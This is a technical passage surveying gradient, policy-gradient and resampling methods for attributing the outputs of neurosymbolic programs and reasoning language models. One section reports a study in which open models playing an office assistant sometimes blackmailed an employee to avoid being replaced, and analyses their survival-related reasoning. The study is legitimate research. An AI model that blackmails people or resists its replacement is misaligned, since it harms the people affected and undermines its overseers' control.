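Recent work makes repeated runs of the symbolic part faster. Marra and colleagues mention KLay, which rearranges logical calculations so that a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel, and A-NeSI, which trains neural networks to approximate probabilistic reasoning so that it can answer repeated queries quickly. They warn that users must check the quality of such approximations for each task. The check has to be strict for perturbation, because an effect is a difference between two outputs. If each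 approximate probability can be off by 0.01, the difference can be off by 0.02, which is a large error for an effect of 0.05. DPNL and EM-NeSy avoid the sampling, because derivatives of exact probabilities already measure the effect of switching a symbol.

### Inputs the model has never seen

More runs don't help if the altered inputs are misleading. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square removes information but also adds a new shape. NS-VQA's detector was trained on pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, so it might detect the square as a new object or become less confident about a neighbouring one. The count would then change for a reason unrelated to the covered pixels. Shapley values require many such inputs, with half the picture missing in scattered pieces. Filling the gaps with realistic content avoids these unnatural pictures, but the score then depends on what the filling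 program generates.

The problem is smaller for a program executor, which has no training data and applies the same rules to any table of valid entries. Changing object 2 from red to green therefore gives a reliable answer about the executor. However, the list of colours has no entry for "no colour" to use as a baseline, so the user must choose a replacement, and the choice can matter. Green and brown would have the same effect on the question about red cubes, but they might have different effects on a question about whether two objects share a colour.

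Unfamiliar inputs can also help a user find a fault. Swapping colours revealed that NS-VQA recognised shapes by their colour, because the swaps created combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training data. Realistic replacements drawn from that data would have kept every cube in its usual colours and so would not have revealed the fault.

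## Can policy-gradient estimates stand in for the gradient?

With a perturbation estimate, the user decides how to alter the input, whereas a model that makes random choices already varies from run to run. If a parser writes `relate_left` with a probability of 0.8, it will write something else in about one run out of five, and comparing the answers shows how the choice affects them. A policy-gradient estimate uses such runs to estimate a derivative with respect to the probabilities. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the basic version of the method, in 1992.

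### The identity

Let $x$ stand for all the random choices in one run and $F(x)$ for the outcome that the program returns. The probability of the choices, $P_\theta(x)$, depends smoothly on some value $\theta$, such as a pixel or an internal value of the network. The outcome of a single run can only jump, but the expected outcome is smooth:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x P_\theta(x)\,F(x)$$

Only the probabilities contain $\theta$, so only they need a derivative. Multiplying and dividing by $P_\theta(x)$ then turns the sum back into an average:

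$$\nabla J = \sum_x F(x)\,\nabla P_\theta(x) = \sum_x P_\theta(x)\,F(x)\,\frac{\nabla P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(x)\big]$$

We estimate the average by running the model many times, multiplying each outcome by the gradient of the log-probability of the choices the model made in that run, and averaging the products. This doesn't require differentiating $F$, so the program can contain lookups, branches or a call to another company's language model. If the random choices are Gaussian shifts of the input, the identity becomes the earlier noise formula.

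For example, a program might return 1 if two independent random bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. If the bits equal 1 with probabilities $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the expected outcome is $pq = 0.54$, and its exact gradient is $(q, p) = (0.6, 0.9)$. The formula is the same as the product version of AND, but here $p$ and $q$ are actual probabilities, and the program only receives 0 or 1.

A run in which both bits are 1 has log-probability $\log p + \log q$, whose gradient is $(1/0.9,\ 1/0.6) = (1.11, 1.67)$. The outcome is 1, so the run contributes these numbers unchanged. Every other run returns 0 and contributes nothing. Since 54% of runs succeed, the contributions average 0.6 and 0.9, the correct values.

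No single run gives an estimate close to that average, however. The estimate for the first bit is either 1.11 or 0, with a variance of about 0.31, so about 120 runs must be averaged to bring the standard error down to 0.05. The estimate for the second bit has a variance of 0.69 and needs about 280 runs.

In a full model, $p$ would come from a neural network. If brightening a pixel raises $p$ at a rate of 0.02, it raises the expected outcome at a rate of $0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.012$. We estimate the derivative across the discrete step from samples, then use backpropagation to compute the rest of the derivative, back to the pixels. NS-VQA could use this method if it drew each label at random instead of picking the one with the highest score.

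### Joint effects

The two bits change the outcome only together, and the mixed derivative of $pq$ is 1. Applying the identity twice gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial p\,\partial q} = \mathbb{E}\left[F\left(\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial q} + \frac{\partial^2 \log P}{\partial p\,\partial q}\right)\right]$$

The last term is zero because the bits are independent. A successful run contributes $1.11 \times 1.67 = 1.85$, and the contributions average 1. Their variance is about 0.85, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 340 runs. Higher-order estimates can have much higher variance. With ten bits that each have a probability of ½, the tenth mixed derivative of their AND is also 1, but its single-run estimate is 1,024 in an average of one run out of 1,024 and 0 otherwise.

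Automatic differentiation can get the second derivative wrong without warning. To get a first derivative, programmers usually differentiate a surrogate loss, $\log P_\theta(x)\cdot\hat F$, in which $\hat F$ is the outcome stored as a fixed number. This gives the right estimate, but differentiating a second time leaves only $\hat F$ times the second derivative of $\log P_\theta(x)$ and omits the product of the two first derivatives. For the AND program, the software would return an interaction of 0, much as it does for a ReLU network.

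*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) also examines a more careful procedure, which builds a new surrogate loss after each differentiation. It gives the right answer for AND but fails when the outcome itself depends on $\theta$. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$ and pays $1 - \theta$ for heads and $1 + \theta$ for tails. The second derivative of the expected payment is −4, but the procedure gives −2. From the third derivative on, it fails even when the outcome does not itself depend on $\theta$.

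Their remedy, DiCE, multiplies each outcome by the factor

$$\frac{P_\theta(x)}{\mathrm{frozen}\big(P_\theta(x)\big)}$$

where "frozen" tells the software to treat the denominator as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the outcome, but it has derivatives of every order. In a successful run of the AND program it is $pq/0.54$. Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives $0.6/0.54 = 1.11$, and differentiating that with respect to $q$ gives $1/0.54 = 1.85$. These are the contributions we worked out by hand.

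Foerster and colleagues checked the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game whose exact derivatives can be calculated. With 100,000 samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true gradient and 0.97 with the true Hessian. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the original method can reduce the noise in first derivatives but has no way to reduce it in higher ones.

### Reducing the noise

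Policy-gradient estimates can have large errors even for inputs that have no effect. Suppose the AND program also receives a third bit, which is 1 with probability 0.9, and ignores it. The true derivative with respect to that probability is 0. A successful run contributes 1.11 to the estimate if the third bit is 1 and −10 if it is 0. These contributions cancel out over many runs, but the per-run variance is 6. After 120 runs the typical error is 0.22, more than four times the error for the first bit, and a user could easily mistake it for a real effect.

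The standard remedy is to subtract a fixed number $b$ from every outcome:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(F(x) - b)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(x)\big]$$

The average doesn't change, because probabilities always sum to 1, so $\nabla\log P_\theta(x)$ averages zero. Researchers call $b$ a baseline, though it is a reference outcome, not a reference input. Foerster and colleagues mention the average outcome as a common choice. In the example, the average outcome is 0.54, and using it as $b$ lowers the variance from 6 to 2.8 for the ignored bit and from 0.69 to 0.29 for the second bit.

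For the first bit, subtracting 0.54 raises the variance from 0.31 to 2.83, because runs in which that bit is 0 used to contribute nothing and now each contribute $(0 - 0.54) \times (-10) = 5.4$. The best constant for this bit is 0.06, which lowers the variance only to 0.27. A reference outcome that suits one input can therefore make the score of another less reliable.

De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2023), in *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick*, reduce the noise in a different way. Their estimator, IndeCateR, takes one choice at a time and tries all its values instead of drawing one. Only the other choices remain random. If the choices are independent, the estimate is

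$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{d}\sum_{v}\nabla P_d(v)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F\big(x^{(n)}\text{ with choice } d \text{ set to } v\big)$$

where $P_d(v)$ is the probability that choice $d$ has the value $v$. For a bit, this amounts to running the program with the bit on, running it again with the bit off, and subtracting. In the AND program, the one-sample variance is 0.24 for the first bit and 0.09 for the second. The ignored bit gets exactly 0 every time, because switching it never changes the outcome.

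De Smet and colleagues prove that IndeCateR's variance is never higher than that of REINFORCE with the same number of samples. However, $N$ samples take up to $D \times K \times N$ runs of the program, where $D$ is the number of choices and $K$ is the maximum number of values per choice. Four runs give IndeCateR one sample for each of the two relevant bits. With the same four runs, REINFORCE has variances of about 0.08 and 0.17, so it does better than IndeCateR on the first bit and worse on the second.

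IndeCateR does better on larger problems. De Smet and colleagues tested it on problems still small enough to calculate the exact gradient, giving IndeCateR one sample and the other methods 1,000. IndeCateR's variance was orders of magnitude lower, even though it used fewer program runs. A version of REINFORCE that compares each run with the average of the others had the smallest bias. The researchers also trained networks to read handwritten digits using only the digits' sum as the label. With 16 digits, only IndeCateR with fresh samples for every digit learned the task consistently.

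IndeCateR also suits explanation because its computation is easy to describe in words. It switches one symbol, reruns the program and averages the effect over values of the other symbols, sampled from the network's predicted probabilities. It is therefore a symbol-level perturbation estimate, and on average it equals the difference in probabilities that exact reasoning would give.

### A derivative through a branch

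The identity also works for programs without random choices, if someone adds randomness to them. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, do this for programs that contain neural networks and must never enter an unsafe state. In their example, a network turns an input $x$ between −5 and 5 into a number $y$. If $y$ is at most 1, the program returns $x + 10$, and otherwise it returns $x - 5$. Any result above 1 is unsafe, so the first branch is always unsafe and the second is always safe. Neither branch contains $y$, so the ordinary gradient doesn't capture the network's influence on safety.

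Yang and Chaudhuri run the program on whole ranges of values. If $y$ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the condition holds on three quarters of that range, so they sample the first branch with probability 0.75. This probability depends smoothly on the network. If $u$ is the upper end of the range, the probability is $3/(u + 2)$, and its slope at $u = 2$ is about −0.19. Raising the network's largest output therefore makes the unsafe first branch less likely, and the slope measures this effect of the network on the condition.

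What happens along a branch can also depend on the network, so their formula has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[F\,\nabla \log P_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F\big]$$

The first term is the effect of switching to another branch, and the second is the ordinary gradient for the branch that ran. Using both terms would also correct the explanation of a module network such as N2NMN, whose ordinary gradient omits how the question's words affect the choice of modules.

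Like a relaxation, the added randomness may lead to an explanation of a different program from the one deployed. The deployed program always takes the same branch for a given input, and the probability of 0.75 is based on treating every value in the range as equally likely. Yang and Chaudhuri also warn that sampling can miss rare paths. If an unsafe path has a probability of 0.001, 100 samples will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the estimate will then leave out that path's gradient.

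### Learning through a black-box program

Researchers have mostly used policy-gradient estimates to train models, such as the question parser in NS-VQA. Yi and colleagues first trained the parser on a small number of questions with correct programs. The parser then sampled programs for further questions, the executor ran them, and each program received a reward if its answer was right. Without the first stage, successes would be too rare. With 40 possible tokens at each of seven positions, for example, there would be about 160 billion programs. The reward applies to the whole program, so training makes every token in a successful program more likely, including tokens that did not contribute to its success.

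Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, try to get a stronger signal from the same runs. They use the term "neural program" for a neural network followed by any program or call to a language model. Their method, ISED, samples sets of symbols from the network's probabilities, runs the program on each set, and records the output. It then adds up the probabilities of the sampled sets that led to each output and differentiates the sums.

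In the paper's worked example, two pictures show digits from 0 to 2 and the program adds them. The network gives the first digit probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the second 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Three samples give $1 + 2 = 3$, $1 + 0 = 1$ and $2 + 1 = 3$. ISED gives the answer 3 a score of $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$ and the answer 1 a score of 0.12. REINFORCE instead adds the logarithms of the probabilities in the successful samples. The total would be the same if the successful pairs were (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it doesn't reflect which digits were paired.

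Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested ISED on 16 tasks:

- eleven arithmetic and logic tasks on handwritten digits
- evaluating handwritten formulas
- solving a sudoku from pictures of digits
- identifying plants from leaves, once with a decision tree and once with GPT-4
- recognising a room by detecting objects and asking GPT-4o what kind of room contains them

Most methods could run the program 100 times per training example. The table shows percentage accuracy on selected tasks. A-NeSI trains a network to imitate the program, and Scallop needs a program written in its own logic language.

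| Task | REINFORCE | IndeCateR | A-NeSI | Scallop | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 74.5 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 91.2 | 80.3 |
| Sum of four digits | 13.8 | 92.6 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 94.1 |
| Handwritten formulas | 88.3 | 95.1 | 3.1 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Leaves, decision tree | 40.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| Leaves, GPT-4 | 53.8 | 69.2 | 72.4 | Not possible | 80.0 |
| Rooms, GPT-4o | 12.2 | 12.7 | 61.5 | Not possible | 68.6 |
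| Sudoku | 79.1 | 66.5 | 26.4 | Timed out | 80.3 |

ISED came first on 8 of the 16 tasks. On sudoku it scored below NASR, which reached 82.8% and is a REINFORCE variant for fine-tuning networks that already work. DeepProbLog timed out on four tasks. Some of the differences are not robust. ISED's accuracy on sums of two digits had a standard deviation of 16 points across ten runs. REINFORCE and IndeCateR also scored lower in an earlier version of the paper, and improved when the researchers used a network without a final softmax layer.

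The number of program runs made a large difference. For sums of eight digits with 80 runs per training example, ISED reached 87.3%, compared with 5.4% for IndeCateR and 8.3% for REINFORCE. With 800 runs, IndeCateR reached 89.6% and ISED 87.7%, while REINFORCE stayed at 8.3%. For sums of 16 digits, ISED reached only 8.1% with 1,600 runs, whereas the version of IndeCateR that draws fresh samples for every digit reached 83.5%.

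ISED's gradient would be a doubtful explanation even if it trains a network well, because it is the gradient of a summary of the sampled runs, not of the program. In the example with two digits, the score of 0.45 happens to equal the exact probability of the answer 3, but ISED then rescales the scores so that their squares sum to 1, which turns 0.45 into 0.97. Outputs that no sample produced, such as 2 and 4, score 0, although their exact probabilities are 0.19 and 0.21.

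Other recent methods also start from sampled symbols. EXAL, which Marra and colleagues mention, samples sets of symbols that agree with the correct answer and reweights them to train the network.

### The average run and the actual answer

REINFORCE and IndeCateR give unbiased estimates of the gradient of the expected outcome. Their error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and one can estimate its size from the spread of the samples. A relaxation such as the steep sigmoid has no comparable measure of error. When a model actually chooses at random and the user wants to know what makes success more likely, the gradient of the expected outcome is the right quantity to estimate.

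However, many deployed models, including NS-VQA, always take the most likely option. In the AND program, such a model would set both bits to 1 and always return 1. Switching either bit off would change the answer, so both matter equally, but the gradient, (0.6, 0.9), is larger for the second bit.

The policy gradient can even have the opposite sign from a bit's effect on the answer. Suppose a program returns 1 if bit $a$ equals the AND of bits $b$ and $c$, which are each independently 1 with probability 0.6. If $a$ is also more likely to be 1 than 0, the most likely bits are all 1, and the program returns 1. Switching $a$ to 0 would change the output to 0, so $a$ supports the answer. But $b$ and $c$ are both 1 in only 36% of random runs, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.36 when $a$ is 1 and 0.64 when $a$ is 0. The derivative of the expected output with respect to the probability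 that $a$ is 1 is therefore $0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$.

This disagreement fades as the network's choices become nearly certain, but REINFORCE also becomes noisier. If a label has a probability of 0.999, another label appears about once in 1,000 runs, and REINFORCE multiplies the outcome of that run by −1,000. IndeCateR avoids this problem because it evaluates the rare label without relying on chance to sample it.

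In training, sampling noise averages out over thousands of updates, but the noise in an explanation of one answer has to average out over runs for that answer alone. Running a short Python program a few thousand times is easy, but calling a language model that many times for each explanation would be slow and expensive. With fewer runs, two people who explain the same answer can get different scores.

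### Attempts to use it for attribution

Policy-gradient estimates rarely appear in published attribution methods. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) takes a related approach, estimating a closed model's gradient from queries and using it to compute attributions. The method requires the model to return a confidence score, so it doesn't cover a program that returns only an answer.

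*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) uses the policy gradient to train a second network that produces the explanations. This explainer assigns each part of an input a probability of being kept. During training, random masks remove parts according to these probabilities, and the reward for a mask is the classifier's output divided by the number of parts kept. Once trained, the explainer needs a single forward pass, which Pan and colleagues report takes over 97% less time than traditional methods for black-box models.

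But the explanation is then the policy, not the gradient. Pan and colleagues want the probabilities to reflect how much each part contributes on average, yet a policy that maximises a reward tends to settle on the best mask. Suppose either of two image patches is enough for the label "dog". Keeping one patch gives a reward of 1 and keeping both gives ½, so the reward alone would lead the explainer to keep one and drop the other, although they are equally important. To counteract this, Pan and colleagues add a term that rewards randomness, but the scores then depend partly on the strength of that term.

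Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, come closer to using the estimate itself as an attribution. They believe they are the first to apply it to the internal components of language models. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, looks for components that help a model reason its way to a correct answer. The model writes out its reasoning, and the method scores the result, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then differentiates the log-probability of each token with respect to an internal value $h_{t,i}$ and weights the derivative by the token's advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. As in integrated gradients, it adds up these derivatives on the way from a baseline $h'_{t,i}$, such as zero, to the actual value:

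$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_t (h_{t,i} - h'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, h_t(\alpha))}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right]d\alpha$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $h_t(\alpha)$ is a point on the path.

Completeness is guaranteed only if the samples come from the same probabilities that one differentiates, so each point on the path needs new texts. Li and colleagues describe weighting the tokens of each generated text at the intermediate points, which suggests that they reuse the texts. Reuse can break completeness even for a program that returns one random bit. If the path raises the probability that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected outcome rises by 0.4, but reusing samples drawn at 0.9 gives $0.9 \times \ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.53$. Subtracting a reference outcome of 0.9, which should make no difference,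 changes the result to 0.20. Such scores may still rank components usefully, but they don't add up to the change in the success rate.

Li and colleagues need the scores only to rank components. They average the scores over a set of questions, pick the highest-scoring components, and multiply their values by a constant while the model generates text. They report that this improved reasoning in small open models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. These tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, although the formula averages over sampled texts. The improvement is evidence that the ranking carries over from sampled to greedy text across many questions, but it doesn't show which components produced the answer to any particular question.

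## What happens when a language model samples its reasoning or calls a tool?

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, randomly draws one, appends it to the text and runs again. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the usual description of a single step, in which the next token follows a categorical distribution whose probabilities come from a softmax over the model's scores. Unlike the softmax, the draw is not smooth. A model that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers makes 4,000 such draws, and each drawn token becomes part of the input for all later draws.

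### Where the discrete steps are

The first discrete step comes before any computation, when the model looks up each token's embedding in a table. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, applies the usual workaround of differentiating with respect to the embeddings.

Some models also have a discrete step inside their layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, keeps the top few and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token. Suppose a router gives two experts weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and keeps only the first. If the first expert would output 5 and the second 1, the layer returns $0.51 \times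 5 = 2.55$. The gradient with respect to the first weight is 5, which implies a fall to 2.45 if the weights trade places. But the layer would then switch to the second expert and return $0.51 \times 1 = 0.51$. The path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the input can cross many such switches, so completeness can fail in these models even without sampling.

The remaining discrete steps are sampling and any calls to outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

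The standard way around the draws is to explain a text that already exists. For a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the model's score for the response is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum has no randomness because the tokens are given. Apart from any expert switches, $F$ is smooth in the prompt's embeddings, and every gradient method applies to it. In one example from Miglani and colleagues, the prompt describes a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and the response lists his interests as golf, hiking and cooking. Using Shapley values, they scored the city 1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. But the score for hiking is calculated with "playing golf" already in the response, and with a different city, the model might have listed something else first.

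### Two routes from prompt to answer

Let $c$ stand for a complete reasoning text and $y$ for the answer. The probability of the answer is an average over all the texts the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

If $x$ is now a single value in the prompt's embeddings, the product rule splits its effect in two:

$$\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x, c)}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct, text held fixed}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \frac{\partial P(c \mid x)}{\partial x}\,P(y \mid x, c)}_{\text{through which text gets written}}$$

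Suppose a question mixes miles and kilometres. In reasoning A, which has a probability of 0.7, the model converts the units and then gives the right answer with probability 0.9. In reasoning B, it forgets to convert them and is right with probability 0.2. Overall it is right with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. Now let some feature of the prompt, such as the prominence of the word "kilometres", raise the probability of A at a slope of 0.5, and so lower that of B at the same rate. Once either text is on the page, the feature makes no further difference. The direct effect is then zero, and the effect through the text is

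$$0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

A user who holds the finished text A fixed and differentiates the probability of the answer gets a gradient of zero for a feature that has a large effect on the answer. The gradient can have the wrong sign too. If the feature also lowered the probability of the right answer at a slope of −0.1 after either text, its total effect would be 0.25, but the gradient with the text fixed would be −0.1.

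Scoring the reasoning and answer together doesn't fix this. The log-probability of reasoning A followed by the right answer is $\log 0.7 + \log 0.9$, and its slope is $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$. This slope measures how much more likely the feature makes this particular response. It would be the same if reasoning B also led to the right answer with probability 0.9, even though the feature would then have no effect on the answer. The calculation omits the 0.2 probability of a right answer after reasoning B, which the model did not write in this run. Only further runs can supply it, either through the policy-gradient identity or through direct comparison.

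If the model always writes the most probable token, the average over texts disappears and the second term becomes a jump. In the example, such a model always writes A. Its answer changes only if the feature drops by more than 0.4, which pushes the probability of A below one half. The chance of a right answer then falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes with discrete changes instead of gradients. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They picked the hinted option at random from those the model had not chosen. To measure the direct effect, they inserted the hint but kept the reasoning text from the run without it, and recorded the change in the probability of the hinted option. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint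 out and substituted the reasoning text the model had written with the hint. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, because the hint may have more influence when combined with the text it led to. The difference is the interaction between hint and text, which vanishes for very small changes.

They focused on texts that never mention the hint. With the professor's remark, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It exceeded the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the sets, while for Gemma-3-4B the direct effect was larger on two. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. The share of the effect that a fixed-text gradient could capture therefore varies with the model and the form of the hint, and one cannot assume in advance that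 it is the larger share. A language model sorted the texts by whether they mentioned the hint, but it recognised only 31% of those that did, so some of the texts classed as not mentioning the hint probably did mention it.

### Running the rest of the text again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer through the text. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a replacement. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. A sentence's importance is how much the distribution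 of final answers differs between the two sets, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that the plan may already determine the calculation that follows. The older method gives the plan no credit because it forces an answer before the model has carried the plan out.

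Bogdan and colleagues also measured effects with the text held fixed, by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, the low correlation means that a sentence's importance in a fixed text is a poor guide to its total effect.

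Sampling makes these estimates noisy. If the right answer has a probability of 0.69, estimating it from 100 runs gives a typical error of 0.046, and the difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.065. The effect of 0.35 in the example with units would stand out from this noise, but an effect of 0.05 would not. At 100 continuations per sentence, a text of 144 sentences needs up to 14,400 continuations.

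Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sampled text is not enough to support any causal claim about a model's reasoning. One of their reasons is that if we remove a sentence and let the model continue, it may make the same point later, which makes the removed sentence look unimportant. They therefore resampled again wherever the point came back, counted the interventions needed to remove it, and computed importance only from runs in which it never returned.

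Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario in which a model, acting as an office assistant, can blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Four open models sometimes did so, and their reasoning often included remarks about their own survival. For each model, the researchers took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Remarks about survival disappeared after one to four interventions, and their absence changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. Someone reading any one of these texts could easily have concluded that self-preservation drove the decision. The estimate uses only runs in which an idea never comes back, and these may differ from the other runs in other ways.

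Macar and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, which is to write a replacement sentence by hand and insert it. They compared four sources of sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, and recorded how often an insertion had no visible effect on the text that followed:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% |
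| Another model's reasoning | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| The same model's reasoning in another run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Resampled from the model at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The difference was larger for the final decision. Resampled sentences reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the effects of the other three kinds clustered near zero. This is the same problem as the grey square on a photograph. The model ignores or corrects a sentence it would never have written at that point, so the perturbation estimate is too small.

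In their last experiment, Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint worked. For each question, they took a text that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and transplanted its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt that had no hint. The hinted answer became more frequent as they transplanted more sentences, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. They had chosen texts that ended in the hinted answer, and any such text would produce some of that rise. They also found, without relying on the transplants, that the token "Wait" was 30% rarer when the model had seen a hint.

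### Explaining the text as it stands

Resampling takes too much computation for everyday use, and a user may want to know about the text on the screen rather than all the texts the model could have written. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish causes inside the network, causes that act on the distribution of possible texts, and causes within one given text. Their method, AttriCoT, addresses the third kind.

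AttriCoT deletes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and runs one forward pass on the remaining text to get the new log-probability of each later sentence. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier sentence adds a fixed amount to a later sentence's log-probability. For a prompt of three sentences and reasoning of 144, this takes about 150 forward passes, and the model generates no new text. AttriCoT needs no gradients, but it needs the model's probability for text the user supplies, which many commercial services don't return.

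On four open reasoning models and five sets of questions, AttriCoT identified the influential sentences better than the attention-blocking method of Bogdan and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the margin was 15% to 30% on a score that tracks how the model's output changes as sentences are removed. In its basic form, without a penalty on large coefficients, the linear fit reproduces the measured changes exactly, so AttriCoT amounts to occlusion for sentences. Like occlusion, it can therefore give a score near zero to both statements of an intermediate result that the model repeats. A second version also deletes random pairs of sentences, but its linear model still has no term for their joint effect.

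Backward-pass methods have a different problem with long reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long document in which it had to find several connected facts. They attributed its final answer with AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through a model by rules adapted to attention. The reasoning text received about 80% of the total score, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. When the model answered directly, the top-scoring tenth of prompt tokens included 26% of the tokens that held the needed facts, but when it reasoned first, this share was less than 10%.

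Pan and colleagues treat this as a loss of faithfulness, but the scores are arguably correct for a different question from the one the user wanted answered. They measure what affects the final answer when the reasoning is held fixed. In that case, the answer depends mostly on the last lines of the reasoning, and the document has little further effect.

Their method, FlashTrace, works backwards in several rounds. It first attributes the answer to everything before it. It then takes the highest-scoring reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores, as a new target and attributes those in turn. It treats a whole span of text as one target, which makes it over 130 times faster than earlier methods. Integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a response of 5,000 tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had already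 traced influence through a graph that links every generated sentence to the prompt and to every earlier sentence. They multiply and add the scores along the graph's paths, and report that this improves faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

These chains lead back to the right part of the prompt more often, but they don't compute the effect through the text. In the example with units, a chain might run from the answer to the sentence that converts the units, and then to the word "kilometres". Getting 0.35 would require comparing the success rate after that sentence with the rate after its alternative, which the chain doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues describe their scores as the amount of information that passes from one token to another, not as a direct causal effect.

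*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in making fixed-text scores exact. The method runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study replaced by a neutral end-of-text token. It then works backward through the model as backpropagation does, but uses secant slopes instead of derivatives. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input. When both inputs of a product change, each gets half the credit for their interaction. The scores then add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability, whatever the size of that change. Like DeepLIFT, which also works with differences, the method depends on a choice of rules for dividing credit.

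With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how improbable the stored response becomes. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.23 and FlashTrace scored 0.35 (lower is better). FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that required looking up several keys in a long document, but not on the three that required finding several values of one key. The test scores the same stored response as the method does, so it can't detect whether a token affects which response the model writes. If a prompt word changed which line of reasoning the model wrote, the test would count only the improbability of the old one, which is 0.71 in the example.

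Other recent work uses ordinary gradients on the fixed text and shares the omission:

- *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients to measure how reasoning steps influence one another and to pick out a core of necessary steps. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with five points gave similar results on 500 mathematics problems.
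- *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) sums integrated gradients over segments of the reasoning. It claims to capture indirect influence as well as direct, but that influence can only run through internal values at later positions, because the later words stay the same.
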